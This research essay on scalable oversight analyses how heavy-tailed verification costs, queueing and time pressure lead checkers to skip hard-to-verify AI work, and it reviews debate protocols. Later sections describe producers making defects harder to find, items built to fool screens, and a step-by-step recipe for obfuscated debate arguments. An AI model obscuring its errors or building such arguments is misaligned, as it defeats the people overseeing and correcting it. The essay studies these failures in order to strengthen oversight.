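# Variance in verification cost as a barrier to scalable oversight

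## What checking AI work costs, and the claim about its variance

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how limited human effort can supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Somebody has to decide whether to accept each piece of work, such as a legal analysis or a change to a computer program. Plans for oversight tend to consider the average effort this decision takes. But a few items may take far more effort to check than the rest, and a checker who is short of time may skip them, letting through any errors they contain.

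### More output than people can read

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early statement of the problem, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its trainers would score it by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug also passes that check. The paper suggests making better use of limited oversight time by combining frequent quick checks with a small number of thorough evaluations. Trainers can do the thorough evaluations on a random sample or on the cases from which the robot would learn most.

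A later definition emphasizes ability instead of time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that this framing misses the more central case, in which an AI takes a great many actions and people would eventually understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough, but don't have time to do that for every action. The aim is then to get better oversight from a given amount of human time.

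Shlegeris grants that some actions are so subtle that judging one would use up the AI project's whole budget, and that for those, calling the check unaffordable or impossible makes no difference. But an overseer of many actions has to set a budget per action, and is unlikely to set it anywhere near that high. A reply under the post gives the example of an AI told to fix a bug, which writes code, runs tests and submits a pull request (a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged). The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. A competent programmer can do this given enough time, but may need to read the record of everything the AI did.

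At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, time to check AI work is already short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote, and checking takes more than reading. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names human code review as a new bottleneck. A bottleneck becomes a failure of oversight when people run out of attention and the work goes ahead unchecked. An agent does no damage while it waits for a human, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the employment study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters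 to the business.

Schemes for scalable oversight try to get more assurance from each hour of human time. One approach is to improve how an agent's work is displayed. Across three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a wordy log of an agent's steps, and they designed an alternative that cut the time people spent finding errors. Another approach hands most of the checking to a cheaper AI judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this for large volumes of work, but acknowledges that such judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. A third approach is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

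In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. Having an expert read the same pages to produce a single training label would be unreasonably expensive. In their protocol, the checker can return the AI to an earlier saved state and question it again, and the checker tests only a sample of the individual judgments behind the AI's answer. In a trial where an image classifier stood in for the expensive judgment, the checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, whereas evaluating the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations.

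That is an enormous saving, but the protocol measures it in consultations, so a question that takes an expert a week counts the same as one that takes a minute. The guarantee also covers only computations whose answer doesn't change when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, which excludes cases where the answer depends entirely on one very time-consuming judgment.

### Mean, median and tail

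Verification cost is the time or money that a checker, such as a reviewer, an auditor or another AI model, needs to decide whether a piece of work is acceptable by a stated standard. The definition includes a standard because a deeper check is nearly always possible. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a little effort catches the obvious errors, but going further requires recomputing the answer independently or consulting a specialist. On one illustrative cost curve in the paper, the second half of a full check costs 40% more than the first half. It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity*, says that people who make something generally know when they have finished, whereas people who check it cannot tell beforehand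 whether it contains an error.

The mean cost is the total cost divided by the number of items. The median is the cost of the middle item when items are ordered by cost. The tail is the high-cost end of that ordering, usually described by a high percentile such as the 95th, which only one item in twenty exceeds. Costs are, loosely speaking, heavy-tailed when rare and very large values make up much of the total.

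Agents' working times give a rough idea of how verification effort might be distributed, although they measure doing the work rather than checking it. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, puts the median time that the coding agent Claude Code works without human intervention at about 45 seconds per step. By January 2026 the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes, sixty times as long. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports on machine checking, in which a verifier can block an agent's proposed actions and require a revision. Adding the verifier multiplied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. With one small model, the 95th percentile reached 355,000 tokens, in episodes where actions were repeatedly blocked and revised. Another model showed a tighter spread, which suggests that the tail depends on the system being checked as well as on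 the task.

A hard case is an item whose verification cost is many times the median. It need not be wrong or important. Time pressure is any quota, deadline, queue or budget that rewards finishing more items per hour. Skipping an item means accepting it unchecked, checking it too little, or putting it off indefinitely. An escaped defect is an error that is still in the work after checking and acceptance.

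### Twenty items and one day

Suppose a checker has eight hours to check twenty items. Nineteen take ten minutes each and one takes ten hours. The median time is ten minutes, and a manager who planned by the median would expect the batch to take three hours and twenty minutes. The mean is 39.5 minutes, so the whole batch takes a little over thirteen hours, and the ten-hour item accounts for 76% of that.

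A checker who begins with the short items finishes all nineteen in just over three hours and has nearly five hours left, less than half of what the hard case needs. A checker who begins with the hard case goes home with nothing finished. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that yields too few judgments for its budget from oversight whose judgments arrive too late, and here a single item can cause either problem. If pay depends on the number of items finished, the checker will almost certainly do the short ones and leave the hard case, completing 95% of the items but only 24% of the work.

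The unevenness does not necessarily make the outcome worse. If each of the twenty items took 39.5 minutes to check, the total would be the same, but in eight hours the checker would finish twelve and leave eight. If errors are spread evenly over the items and a finished check always catches them, 40% of the errors go uncaught in the even batch and only 5% in the uneven one. The uneven batch comes out worse only if its hard case holds more than 40% of the errors, or of the harm they would do. Checking times alone cannot show whether it does.

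It also matters whether the checker can predict how long each item will take. If a ten-hour item is labelled as such, the manager can book a second day or send it to a specialist. Unpredictable times are harder to manage, because the checker may spend an hour on what looked like a ten-minute item and still not know whether ten minutes or nine hours remain. The checker then needs something like a time cap, which limits the effort spent on one item, and a rule for what to do at the limit, such as accepting the item, rejecting it or passing it on.

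The producer of the work can also deliberately make it harder to check. Guan and colleagues mention the best-known example, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes the flaw in an argument very hard for its opponent to find. Such cases would be concentrated where the producer has something to hide, rather than arising by chance. If work were accepted whenever the time allowed for checking ran out, the producer would have an incentive to create more of them.

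### The claim in four links

The claim that variance in verification cost is a barrier to scalable oversight depends on four assumptions, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Verification costs are heavy-tailed.
2. They are hard to predict before checking starts.
3. Time pressure makes checkers skip the hard cases.
4. The skipped cases hold more than their share of the errors or the harm.

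Two related arguments reach a similar conclusion in fewer steps. The more common one concerns volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once submissions persistently exceed what reviewers can handle, given that reviewing capacity grows slowly and submitters can easily expand their output. This would happen even if every item took the same effort to check.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) lets verification costs differ between tasks. It compares each task's cost with a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to have that task checked. The cost rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, which ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture investment. It falls with the expert's experience. When the cost exceeds the budget, firms may deploy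 the AI's work unverified, because they keep the gain and others bear much of the risk. But the model treats both cost and budget as known beforehand, so it leaves out checks that turn out to cost more or less than expected. The variance claim adds that a group of checkers with enough hours on average could still miss the errors that are expensive to find.

People who doubt the claim can answer that checkers can pool their capacity. Suppose four checkers have twenty items each, and one of the eighty is a hard case. One checker takes it and finishes the next morning. The other three share the 79 short items, and none of them needs more than four and a half hours. Nobody has to skip anything, as long as the team has enough hours to cover the mean checking time and the person with the hard case isn't penalized for a low count.

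They can also say that uneven verification effort is an advantage wherever an easily obtained signal identifies the hard cases. Nearly all the items then take very little effort to check, and scarce experts can focus on the few that need them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included a version of this idea, which is called triage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that automated monitoring direct human attention to the cases that need judgment, while a named person still makes the final decision. It adds that nearly all of its empirical evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long stretches.

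The code review tool described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* already gives large or complex changes a deeper read and trivial ones a light pass. It found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50, so size helps predict the number of issues, although the small changes had more per line. One single-line change looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. The failure was obvious once pointed out, so it is a poor example of a hard case. It still shows that a signal that predicts the reviewer's workload may be a weak guide to where the danger is.

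Another, blunter objection is that skipping the hard case may be the right decision. In the batch of twenty, it takes sixty times as long to check as a short item, so an hour on it is better spent than an hour on short items only if it holds more than sixty times the expected harm of a short item. "More than their share" can therefore mean more per item or more per hour of checking, and the second is a far higher bar. If the hard case meets that higher bar, a checker who skips it has used the time badly. Otherwise, the checker may have spent limited time where it caught the most errors, even though a bad one got through.

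### Which evidence bears on which link

We can work out in theory what follows if verification costs are heavy-tailed or if a producer can raise them, but we need records of real checking to show whether either is true. Logs of how long reviewers spend on each item provide evidence about how the costs are distributed and whether anything visible at the start, such as the size of a change, predicts them. Case histories of very long checks, such as those of mathematical proofs, show how long checking can take but not how often it takes that long. Triage systems in daily use provide a practical test of whether costs can be predicted.

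Logs are weaker evidence about skipping, since a short review may mean an easy item or a hurried reviewer. Natural experiments, in which the workload changes for reasons unrelated to the item, help distinguish the two, as do controlled experiments in which the researcher sets the time limit. Surveys can pick up skipping that logs miss, to the extent that people are willing to admit to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the reviewer who skims as weighing effort against benefit, and cites research in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The finding about effort supports the claim, but the one about salience counts against it where hard cases are visibly important, because people may then make the effort to check them.

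Whether the skipped cases are worse than the rest is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody checked them. Testing it means going back to check a sample in full, or tracing later failures to the reviews that missed them. Auditors have long had to decide what to assume about items they cannot check, and their rules are a useful precedent, though not proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that limited expensive oversight should prevent harm in the average case but may not in rare failures. That claim is about how often harm occurs, which is separate from how long checking takes. A rare failure may take a minute to recognise, and an item that takes ten hours to check may be fine.

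## Theory of queues, time limits and search: what uneven costs do to a checker

Most checkers face a queue that keeps refilling, unlike the single batch of twenty items in the previous section. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long work will wait when some checks take far longer than others. The prediction depends on how checking times are distributed, so "heavy-tailed" needs a strict definition here.

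S is the time it takes to check a randomly chosen item, and E[S] is its mean. The distribution of S is heavy-tailed if the chance that a check lasts longer than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The formal condition in IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* is that the mean of e^(tS) is infinite for every positive t. Two common families meet this condition. In the lognormal, the logarithm of S follows a bell curve, and in the Pareto, the tail follows a power law.

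A mixture of ten-minute and ten-hour checks fails the strict test because no check takes longer than ten hours, but a single ten-hour check can still take up a checker's whole day. For a queue, a more useful measure is the squared coefficient of variation, C² = Var(S)/E[S]², which is the variance of the checking time divided by the square of its mean. C² is 0 if every check takes equally long and 1 if the times follow an exponential distribution. In the batch of twenty it is about 10.6.

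Computing jobs can be far more uneven than that. Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, cite a study of jobs on Borg, Google's system for assigning work to machines. C² was 23,000, and the largest 1% of jobs made up 99% of the work. These figures are for machine time, and human checking times may vary much less.

### Waiting for one checker

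Suppose items arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and a single checker takes them in order of arrival, finishing each before starting the next. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait W before an item's check begins:

W = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × E[S]

Here ρ (rho) is the load, the fraction of time the checker is busy. It equals the arrival rate times the mean checking time and must be below 1.

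Virtamo, in *The M/G/1/ queue*, derives the formula from the state of the queue when a new item arrives. If the checker is busy, the new item must wait for the current check to end and then for everything ahead of it in the queue. A random arrival is more likely to land in a long check than in a short one, because long checks take up more of the day. On average, the current check therefore has E[S] × (1 + C²)/2 left to run. With a mean of 30 minutes, that is 15 minutes when all checks are equal and six and a half hours when C² is 25. The factor ρ/(1−ρ) combines the chance that the checker is busy with the effect of the queue behind the current item.

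At a load of 80%, that factor is 4. With a mean check of 30 minutes, the mean wait is one hour at C² = 0, two hours at C² = 1 and 26 hours at C² = 25. In all three cases, the checker does the same amount of work and is idle for a fifth of the time. A manager who planned from the mean alone would have no reason to expect the 26-hour wait. The load would have to fall to about 24% to cut the wait at C² = 25 to two hours, leaving the checker idle for more than three quarters of the time.

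Harchol-Balter and Scully give a related approximation that replaces the 1 in the formula with the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. Under this approximation, an AI system that submits its work in bursts lengthens the wait even if every check takes the same time.

The variance can also be infinite. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), and when α lies between 1 and 2 the mean is finite but the variance is not. Heyman (2000) notes that the mean delay is then infinite too. If the load is below 100%, each item still waits only a finite time, but the average of the recorded waits does not converge. *Heavy Loads and Heavy Tails* (2023) describes results in which the rescaled waiting time still approaches a definite distribution as the load nears capacity, although the scaling differs from the finite-variance case. Infinite variance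 may matter little in practice. Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues, in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, point out that real requests to a web server have a maximum size, so the variance is very high rather than infinite. A time cap on checking also keeps the variance finite.

### What a checker gains by skipping

The formula assumes the checker never skips anything. An invented example illustrates the temptation to skip. Checking times follow a lognormal distribution, chosen for convenience, with a mean of 30 minutes, and the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation (σ) of 1.8. The median check then takes about 6 minutes, and C² is about 24.5.

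Items that take more than two hours make up about 5% of the total but 55% of the work. They average 5.8 hours each, and the rest average 14 minutes. A checker who drops the long ones on sight completes a little over four checks an hour instead of two, so a quota would give checkers an incentive to drop them.

Now suppose that 2% of the ordinary items are defective and 20% of the long ones are. The dropped 5% then hold about a third of all the defects. If both groups had the same defect rate, the dropped items would hold only about 5%. The damage therefore depends on the fourth link in the claim, that skipped cases hold more than their share of the errors, and we can't establish that from queueing theory.

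Dropping long items on sight also assumes that the checker can recognise them. A checker who can't has to work on each one for two hours before giving up. The table compares both approaches with checking everything, for a checker who starts at 80% load.

| | Check everything | Drop long items on sight | Stop at two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time spent per arriving item | 30 min | 13 min | 19 min |
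| Full checks completed per hour of work | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Load | 80% | 36% | 51% |
| Mean wait before a check starts | 25.5 hours | 13 min | 35 min |
| Share of defects in items not fully checked | 0 | 33% | 33% |

Stopping a check at two hours loses some of the gain in throughput but still removes nearly all of the wait, and the checker doesn't have to predict anything. So unpredictability weakens the incentive to skip without removing it. Unpredictability also fades as the check goes on, because the time already spent indicates how much is left. In this example, the expected time is 30 minutes at the start. After an hour without finishing, the expected time remaining is two and a half hours, and after two hours it is nearly four, so the checker has more reason to give up as the check continues.

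Whether giving up on a long item is a mistake depends on what else the checker could do with the time. Harchol-Balter and Scully describe a standard rule for trading importance against length, which gives priority to the job with the highest cost of delay per unit of remaining time. A hundred hours spent on ordinary items covers about 425 of them and reaches 8.5 defects, while the same time spent on long items covers 17 and reaches 3.4. By this rule, a checker with an endless supply of ordinary items should prefer them, unless a defect in a long item does at least two and a half times as much harm as one in an ordinary item. But at 80% load, the checker in the table has enough hours to check everything, so skipping long items shortens the queue but lets a third of the defects through.

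### Sharing the work

Large organisations can absorb much of this unevenness. For n independent items, the standard deviation of the total time is C/√n times the mean total. With C² = 25, that is 50% of the mean for 100 items and 5% for 10,000. One person with a hundred items should expect about 50 hours of work, give or take 25. A department with ten thousand should expect about 5,000 hours, give or take 250, and can hire accordingly.

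This result depends on the costs being independent. If a new version of an AI model starts producing work in an unfamiliar style, many checks may become slow at once. Even a shared cause that is barely noticeable when comparing two items can account for most of the variation in the total for ten thousand. When C is 5, a correlation of just 0.01 between the costs of any two items keeps the relative spread at 50% or more, however many items the department handles.

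Pooling also shortens the wait. Harchol-Balter and Scully compare several servers that each have their own queue with the same servers sharing one queue. If checking times are exponential, sharing divides the mean delay for items that have to wait by the number of servers. At 80% load and an average of 30 minutes a check, that delay drops from two and a half hours with one checker to half an hour with five. All the checkers are also less likely to be busy at once, and one hard case no longer blocks all the short items behind it.

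A limit on unfinished work also helps. The formula for W assumes that new items arrive regardless of how many are already waiting. In a closed system, a new job enters only when an earlier one has left. Harchol-Balter and Scully report that variability in job length then has much less effect on delay, especially when the limit is low. An AI agent that must get approval for one change before it starts the next works this way. This keeps queues short, but agents sit idle while they wait for approval.

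### Doing the short items first

The checker can also change the order in which it handles jobs. Under shortest-remaining-processing-time scheduling, the server always works on the job with the least time left, interrupting a long job whenever a shorter one arrives. No other order gives a lower mean response time on a single server. The worry is that long jobs will wait indefinitely while shorter ones keep arriving.

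Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001), in *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, examined that worry for a single server with random arrivals, focusing on heavy-tailed job lengths. They compared the policy with processor sharing, which gives every waiting job an equal slice of the server's time, and found surprisingly little unfairness to long jobs.

Harchol-Balter and colleagues explain why. Under equal sharing, a long job competes with everything in the queue, including longer jobs. Under shortest-first scheduling, it competes only with work that has less time left. In the lognormal example, an item of just under two hours would compete with items that fill only 36% of the checker's time, even though the total load is 80%. The longest job has to wait for everything else, but if the load isn't too close to 100%, an idle period soon arrives and the job can start. As it runs, its remaining time shrinks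 and its priority rises. When Harchol-Balter and colleagues tried shortest-first scheduling on a web server at 95% load, only 500 of a million requests finished later than under equal sharing.

That result depends on knowing how long each job will take. For a web server, file size predicts this closely, but a checker usually has only a guess. Guesses can still be useful. In the simulations in *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019), a shortest-first policy that relied on estimates finished more than 98% of jobs in less than twice their own length. Another policy needs no estimates, because it always serves the job that has received the least processing time so far. *Analysis of LAS Scheduling for Job Size Distributions with High Variance* (Rai, Urvoy-Keller and Biersack, 2003) found that when job lengths were highly variable, more than 99% of jobs did better under this policy than under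 equal sharing, with a negligible penalty for the rest. A person following it, though, would have to put down a difficult check each time a new one came in. A computer can resume an interrupted job where it left off, but someone halfway through a long argument may have to start again.

With a time cap, the checker has less to remember. Harchol-Balter and Scully describe a scheme in which every job starts in a queue for short jobs, and any that reaches the limit restarts from scratch in a queue for long ones. (Programs that search for mathematical proofs also use restarts.) With the two-hour cap in the lognormal example, the first checker would be busy 51% of the time and a specialist who took over the long items 44%. Together they would work 19% more hours than one checker who never stopped partway through an item, because the specialist would repeat the first two hours of work on each long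 item. In exchange, short items would wait about half an hour and nobody would have to accept anything unchecked.

All of these policies also need a queue that eventually clears. If more work arrives than the server can do, shortest-first scheduling puts off the longest jobs forever, which in effect skips them even if nobody decided to. If 20% more work arrived than the checker in the lognormal example can handle, items longer than about 14 hours would never be finished. These are only 0.3% of the items, so a report on the number of completed checks would look excellent, but they contain 17% of the work. Rai and colleagues prove that the least-attention policy has a similar threshold in overload, below which jobs have a finite mean response time. In one of their examples, jobs up to the 99th percentile were below it.

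*SPLIT* (2026) shows that, with several servers, shortest-first scheduling keeps a very large job waiting as long as smaller jobs occupy every server, and once one is free, the large job runs on that one alone. Grosof and Hurtado-Lange (2025), in *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads*, devised a policy that sometimes puts large jobs ahead of small ones to keep more servers busy, and proved that it lowers mean response time at every load. If the team of four in the previous section left its ten-hour check until last, it would clear the 79 short items in about three hours and twenty minutes, and then three people would be idle while the fourth finished the check. The batch would take more than thirteen hours, instead of the ten it would take if one person started the long check first.

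### How long to look for an error

A checker often chooses how long a check takes by deciding when to stop looking, whereas queueing models treat each check as a job with a fixed length. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the choice of when to stop with the mathematics of search, which the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group worked on in the 1940s.

In the model, an AI's draft has one defect that matters with probability q, and otherwise has none. If the defect is there, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ (kappa) minutes, so the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A defect that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that the checker misses takes up c minutes of somebody's time later, with c greater than R. The checker knows all of these numbers and wants to minimise the expected total time.

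Each further minute of checking costs one minute and reduces the expected loss by q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ. The checker should stop when that saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, it is best not to check. In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect means ten hours lost, and q† is 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes for a draft with a 10% chance of being defective, and less than a minute for one with a 1% chance.

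Both drafts leave the checker with the same rate of escaped defects, q† = 0.85%. As the AI improves, the checker spends less time checking, and the finished work gets better only once the AI's error rate drops below q†. This constant rate depends on checking for a fixed period. In a variant where the checker stops at the first defect, Lijo found escape rates of 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% for drafts with error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, so slightly more defects escaped when the model was better.

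A checker who trusts the AI too much may believe that its error rate is m times lower than it is. If that checker still checks something, m times as many defects escape and the expected total cost rises by κ(m − 1 − ln m). In the example with m = 10, the checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 once the extra defects are counted. If the checker instead believes the error rate is 10 times higher than it is, the loss is only 7 minutes. Lijo also tested, in an experiment with AI reviewers, the prediction that too much trust makes work faster but worse.

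The model has a single κ, so every draft is equally hard to search. Letting κ differ between drafts shows how long an optimal checker would spend on a hard one. With Lijo's costs and an error rate of 10%, the best checking time rises as κ increases from 5 minutes, peaks at about 22 minutes when κ is also about 22, and then falls. At κ = 50 the checker should spend only 8 minutes, less than at κ = 5, and 8.5% of such drafts go out with a defect. Once κ passes 59 minutes, the best checking time is zero.

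So even without a quota or deadline, a rational checker would skip the hardest items if the stakes were the same for all of them. Higher stakes would justify checking them, but if finding a defect takes sixty times as long, the avoidable loss from missing it has to be sixty times as great to bring the escape rate back to 0.85%. The checker would also need to know κ in advance, which is difficult according to the second link of the claim.

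Exponential detection is a restrictive assumption because it means that a search that has failed for an hour is as likely to succeed in the next minute as it was in the first. Lijo also tried Weibull distributions, which allow the chance of success to rise or fall with time. With these, the best checking time was no longer proportional to the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changed as the AI improved. Over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and neither slower nor better in the other.

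One of those distributions, with a shape parameter of 0.5, is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and describes searches in which the easy finds come early and the rest may take very long. If the mean search time stays at 5 minutes and the other costs stay the same, then under the best policy 0.5% of drafts pass with an undetected defect when the AI's error rate is 1%, 1.6% when it is 10%, and 2.2% when it is 30%. With this distribution, a better AI leads to fewer undetected defects as well as faster work. But when the AI is often wrong, the heavy tail leaves more errors behind than the exponential model predicts, because finding the last ones takes more time than they are worth.

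Lijo's model also gives the amount of checking needed to find out that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no defects. Applying the same standard to the items over two hours in the lognormal example would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A checker who routinely skips hard cases never collects this evidence, so mistaken trust in those cases can last.

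### If a producer gains by passing checks

Lijo treats the difficulty of finding a defect as given, but a producer who profits whenever work passes has a reason to make defects harder to find. In the example, with an error rate of 10%, the checker catches most defects and about 91% of drafts pass without correction. Halving the error rate raises the share that pass to 96%. Making defects ten times harder to find, with the error rate unchanged, raises it to 98.5%. Beyond κ = 59 minutes, everything passes because the checker has stopped looking.

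Obscuring errors can therefore benefit a producer more than removing them, even against a checker who responds optimally. The producer needn't intend to deceive. If a training process rewards an AI for work that checkers accept, it favours accuracy, but also any habit that makes errors slower to find, such as long-winded explanations or an unusual structure. The strength of this effect depends on how easy it is to obscure errors compared with avoiding them, which the model doesn't specify.

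The checker can change the producer's incentive by choosing what happens when a check reaches the time limit. If the checker rejects work it hasn't finished checking, hard-to-check work loses its advantage and the producer gains by making errors easy to rule out. But this rule also rejects good work that is unavoidably hard to check, and there may be a lot of it if checking times have a heavy tail. Passing unfinished checks to a specialist avoids both problems only while the specialist has enough hours, and a producer who can create hard cases at will can use up those hours.

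### Screening before the expensive check

In another kind of model, a checker uses a quick screen to decide which items to verify fully. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyzes how much a checker can learn by screening K items and fully verifying at most B of them. A fraction p of the items are informative, meaning that verifying them would reduce the checker's uncertainty about the question at issue. The quality of the screen, J, is the information, in bits, that the screening signal carries about whether an item is informative.

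Verifying B items at random yields an informative one with probability p. The paper proves that, with screening, the share of informative items among those verified can be at most

p + 0.59 × √(JK/B).

Multiplying by B gives a gain that grows with √(JKB), so doing more quick screening can partly make up for limited verification time. If 1% of 10,000 items are informative and there is time to verify only 100, even a very weak screen, with J = 0.001 bits, could in principle raise the informative share of the verified items from 1% to nearly 20%.

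That is a ceiling, and how close the checker can get to it depends on the distribution of screening scores. The simplest policy is to verify the items with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this policy reaches only about 2% of the ceiling in this example, according to the paper's approximation for weak screens. Screening more items doesn't help much. Going from the best one in a hundred to the best one in ten thousand raises the average score of the selected items from 2.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 4, the same change raises it from about 6 to about 25. A heavy tail is an advantage here because a few items score so far above the rest that finding them justifies a very large amount of screening.

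However, this tail is in the scores, while the tail that causes trouble for checkers is in the costs. In the model, each verification uses one unit of B however long it takes, and You's paper lists uneven verification costs as future work. Ignoring differences in cost can reverse the ranking. In the lognormal example, the long items are ten times as likely to be defective, so a screen that looked for defects would send them to the front. With a budget of 100 checks, that is correct, because the checker finds 20 defects instead of 2. With a budget of 100 hours, however, checking the ordinary items reveals more than twice as many defects as checking the long ones. A screen for work with very uneven costs therefore has to estimate time as well as risk.

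The theorems also assume that nobody is trying to fool the screen. You's discussion of the results acknowledges that adversaries can design items whose easily checked features resemble those of true ones. A producer might then get a bad item past the first stage by making it look ordinary, and past the second by giving it a flaw that takes too much work to find.

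## Theory and tests of debate: when a flaw is expensive to find

A checker working alone has to do the whole search for a well-hidden flaw, and may reasonably give up. Debate is meant to shift that search to a second AI system, about as capable as the first, which is rewarded for finding the flaw and pointing to it. The judge then has to settle only the small part of the work that the two systems dispute.

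### How debate shortens a check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical question.

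A debate is short because it follows only one line of argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large pull request. A second AI says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it, the second disputes a single call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A judge can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

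To show how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check answers to problems in NP if a single AI supplies a proof. If two AIs debate optimally, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps.

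One of their examples is counting the primes below a very large number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half has a wrong count, and the second debater says which. The first debater then does the same for that half, and so on until a single number remains. The judge does some addition and tests one number for primality.

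The theorem limits the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. In the prime example, the second debater has to know which half contains the error at every split, which could mean counting the primes in both. The authors called these results analogies and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In their small experiment, two programs competed to persuade an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

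*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. For a computation made of simple logic gates, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's location, its claimed output and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a computation with a million gates.

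The title describes debate as efficient with the judge's time, but the theorem measures how many bits the judge reads and counts every bit equally. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether reading so few bits would still be enough if that power were limited.

### Debates between people about physics

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. The early problems were ordinary tricks by dishonest debaters, who were evasive, used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, or made claims that were each true but misleading together.

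To stop this, the researchers changed the rules so that debaters had to set out explicit claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. For the ambiguity problem, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under dispute, so it can't tailor its answers to the dispute.

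One problem survived all the changes. Dishonest debaters could often build the kind of obfuscated argument described earlier, with a fatal error that even they couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
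3. Make sure the sub-claim is substantial enough to support your answer if people accept it, and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Repeat many times.

By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has several relevant false claims to build on. If a wrong answer rests on ten independent sub-claims, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in a thousand. Both sides can therefore be sure that the argument has a flaw without knowing where it is.

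The researchers drew the arguments as trees, in which each claim branches into the sub-claims that support it. In the dishonest trees, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments looked similar. Two partial honest trees already had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument expanded, and an error in any one of many nodes could invalidate the conclusion.

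The honest side also needed very precise judging. At the end of a branch, the debaters' largest disagreement was sometimes between a probability of 96% and one of about 100%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable. Even a judge who met that standard would have a 26% chance of making at least one mistake over 30 independent judgements.

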